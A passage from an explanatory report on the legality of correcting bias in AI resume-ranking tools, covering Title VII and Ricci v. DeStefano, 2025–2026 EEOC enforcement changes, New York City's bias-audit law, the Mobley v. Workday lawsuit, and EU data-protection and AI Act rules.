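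The ban does not cover age or disability. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A flat correction that offsets a penalty on older applicants therefore faces fewer federal obstacles than one for race or sex, although some state laws protect younger workers too.

### Whether a resume score is a test

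Title VII does not define "employment related tests", and it is unsettled whether the phrase covers a score that software gives to a resume. One argument for covering resume scores is that employers use them as they use test scores, measuring every applicant on a common scale and applying a cutoff. Adjusting either kind of score by race raises the same objection.

However, people usually take a test by answering questions or performing tasks, while a resume is a record of what they have done. Congress also used the broader phrase "employment practice" in the neighbouring rules on disparate impact and motivating factors, so its choice of "tests" in the ban suggests it meant something narrower.

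Courts have not always applied the ban literally, even to tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It ruled that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physical differences between the sexes and burden both equally. That reasoning would be hard to extend to resumes, where no physical difference explains the scores.

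Even if a resume score is not a test, adding points by race is still a decision based on race, though the employer would have more room to argue for an exception, such as the one the Supreme Court described in 2009.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

That exception comes from a dispute over firefighter promotion exams in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003, 118 firefighters took exams for lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 White candidates passed, compared with 3 of 8 Black candidates and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratio was 0.59 for both minority groups. No Black candidate scored high enough on either exam for immediate promotion.

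New Haven feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results of its firefighter promotion exams. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race, which was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

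Besides unequal pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good, less discriminatory alternative. The majority reasoned from the 1991 ban that if an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it should not be able to discard the whole test to get a better racial balance. It added that the city would have broken the ban if it had grouped scores into bands after seeing the results to make minority candidates' scores look higher.

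An employer who discards a shortlist because its impact ratio is 0.46 is in much the same position as New Haven. A paired-resume audit is better evidence because it can show that the ranker itself lowers people's scores for something unrelated to the job. An employer with a large, clear audit result could probably justify discarding the ranking and scoring everyone again with a repaired system. The ruling gives much less support for keeping the ranking and adding points to one group.

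### Changing the model before use

*Ricci* leaves employers more freedom before anyone takes a test. The majority said employers may consider how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The New Haven candidates had already studied for their exams and earned their results, but nobody has a claim to the score an earlier version of a model would have given them.

Choosing between models is the easiest option to defend. Anzenberg and colleagues showed that two models can give the same candidates very different impact ratios. If both models predicted job performance equally well, an employer could pick the one with the higher ratio before opening applications. Refusing to do so might itself support a disparate-impact claim. The employer would score every applicant with the same model and change no scores afterwards.

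The law is less clear about what developers may do during training. A developer might use group labels to find and remove features that lower one group's scores without helping to predict performance. The finished model would not need to know an applicant's group. But a developer could also train the model to detect the group and add 2 points internally. This gives the same scores as a flat correction, and it would be odd if it were lawful just because the addition happens inside the software. Models trained to select groups at equal rates, such as the pymetrics models with their constraint against adverse impact, fall between these cases. It is unsettled whether they count as lawful design or as a hidden adjustment.

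### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability and to review pending investigations and lawsuits. In May, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said the agency would not pursue cases against neutral practices with unequal outcomes, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The chair was Andrea Lucas. In September 2025, the Office of Bobby Scott, a Democratic congressman, condemned reported plans to end investigations of complaints that alleged only disparate impact.

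On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including its guidelines on employee selection, was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race.

Former agency leaders disputed this in a response that the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises. They argued that the opinion relied heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignored how the majority had reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. They also objected to treating selection procedures as job-related by default. That presumption would greatly affect a case about a resume ranker, because the statute requires the employer to prove that the practice is job-related.

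On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The same day, it voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Those company reports covered employees, not applicants, so they never included selection rates for a ranker.

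Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the June opinion left private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. Some states are also adding rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer who stopped measuring selection rates because federal agencies had lost interest could still have to explain those rates in court.

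### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to measure bias in software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The software must have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

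The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. In the running example, with groups of equal size, the median is 68. About 58% of A and 42% of B score above it, which gives an impact ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.46 on the actual shortlist.

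A ratio calculated at the median can also pass the four-fifths rule despite a penalty. If the groups were equally qualified and a penalty lowered B's scores by 2 points, the published ratio would be 0.85, above the rule's 0.8 threshold. At a cutoff that passes 10% of A, the ratio would be 0.69. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require a paired-resume audit, so an employer can comply without learning whether the gap comes from a penalty.

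Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The small number of published problems is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

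### The Workday case

The largest US test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after employers that used the software had rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join a collective claim.

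Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 mainly concerned California law and disability, though Gao and colleagues describe it more broadly, as requiring Workday to face claims about Black applicants, women and older workers. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's law can apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And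 Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct without proof that its customers are liable. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. An audit that changes only the applicant's name would miss this effect.

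The plaintiffs have had trouble getting data to measure any disparity. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe an order of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its bias tests. Workday said its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were for legal advice, not business use. The court also ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. A company that tests its ranker in order to set a correction may not be able to withhold the results on the same grounds, because improving a product is a business purpose. This gives companies a reason to keep testing separate from correcting the ranker, which makes both less useful.

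Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent a wider class of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

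Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications fail anyway and we can't tell whether the features changed the selection rate from a list of failures reported by people who chose to sue. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

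### European Union rules on sensitive data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits employers from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, which can prevent them from measuring the gaps they would need to correct. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so employers can usually measure gaps between men and women more easily than gaps between ethnic groups.

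Gao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. For these systems, an exception in Article 10(5) lets the provider, usually the company that builds the system, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

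The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules on recruitment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems. Employers need to check the Act's current text for the start date and who may use the exception.

The exception fits a one-off repair of the model better than a flat correction. A flat correction needs a group label for every new applicant, so the employer could not delete the data and keep using the method. A paired-resume audit with invented applicants needs no real person's ethnicity, so a company that could measure the penalty this way would struggle to show that it strictly needed applicants' real data to detect it.

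EU equality law also limits preferential treatment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women ahead of better-qualified men. Within-group norming by sex would face a similar objection whenever part of the score gap reflects qualifications. A flat correction that matches the penalty is easier to defend because it aims to give equally qualified people equal scores.
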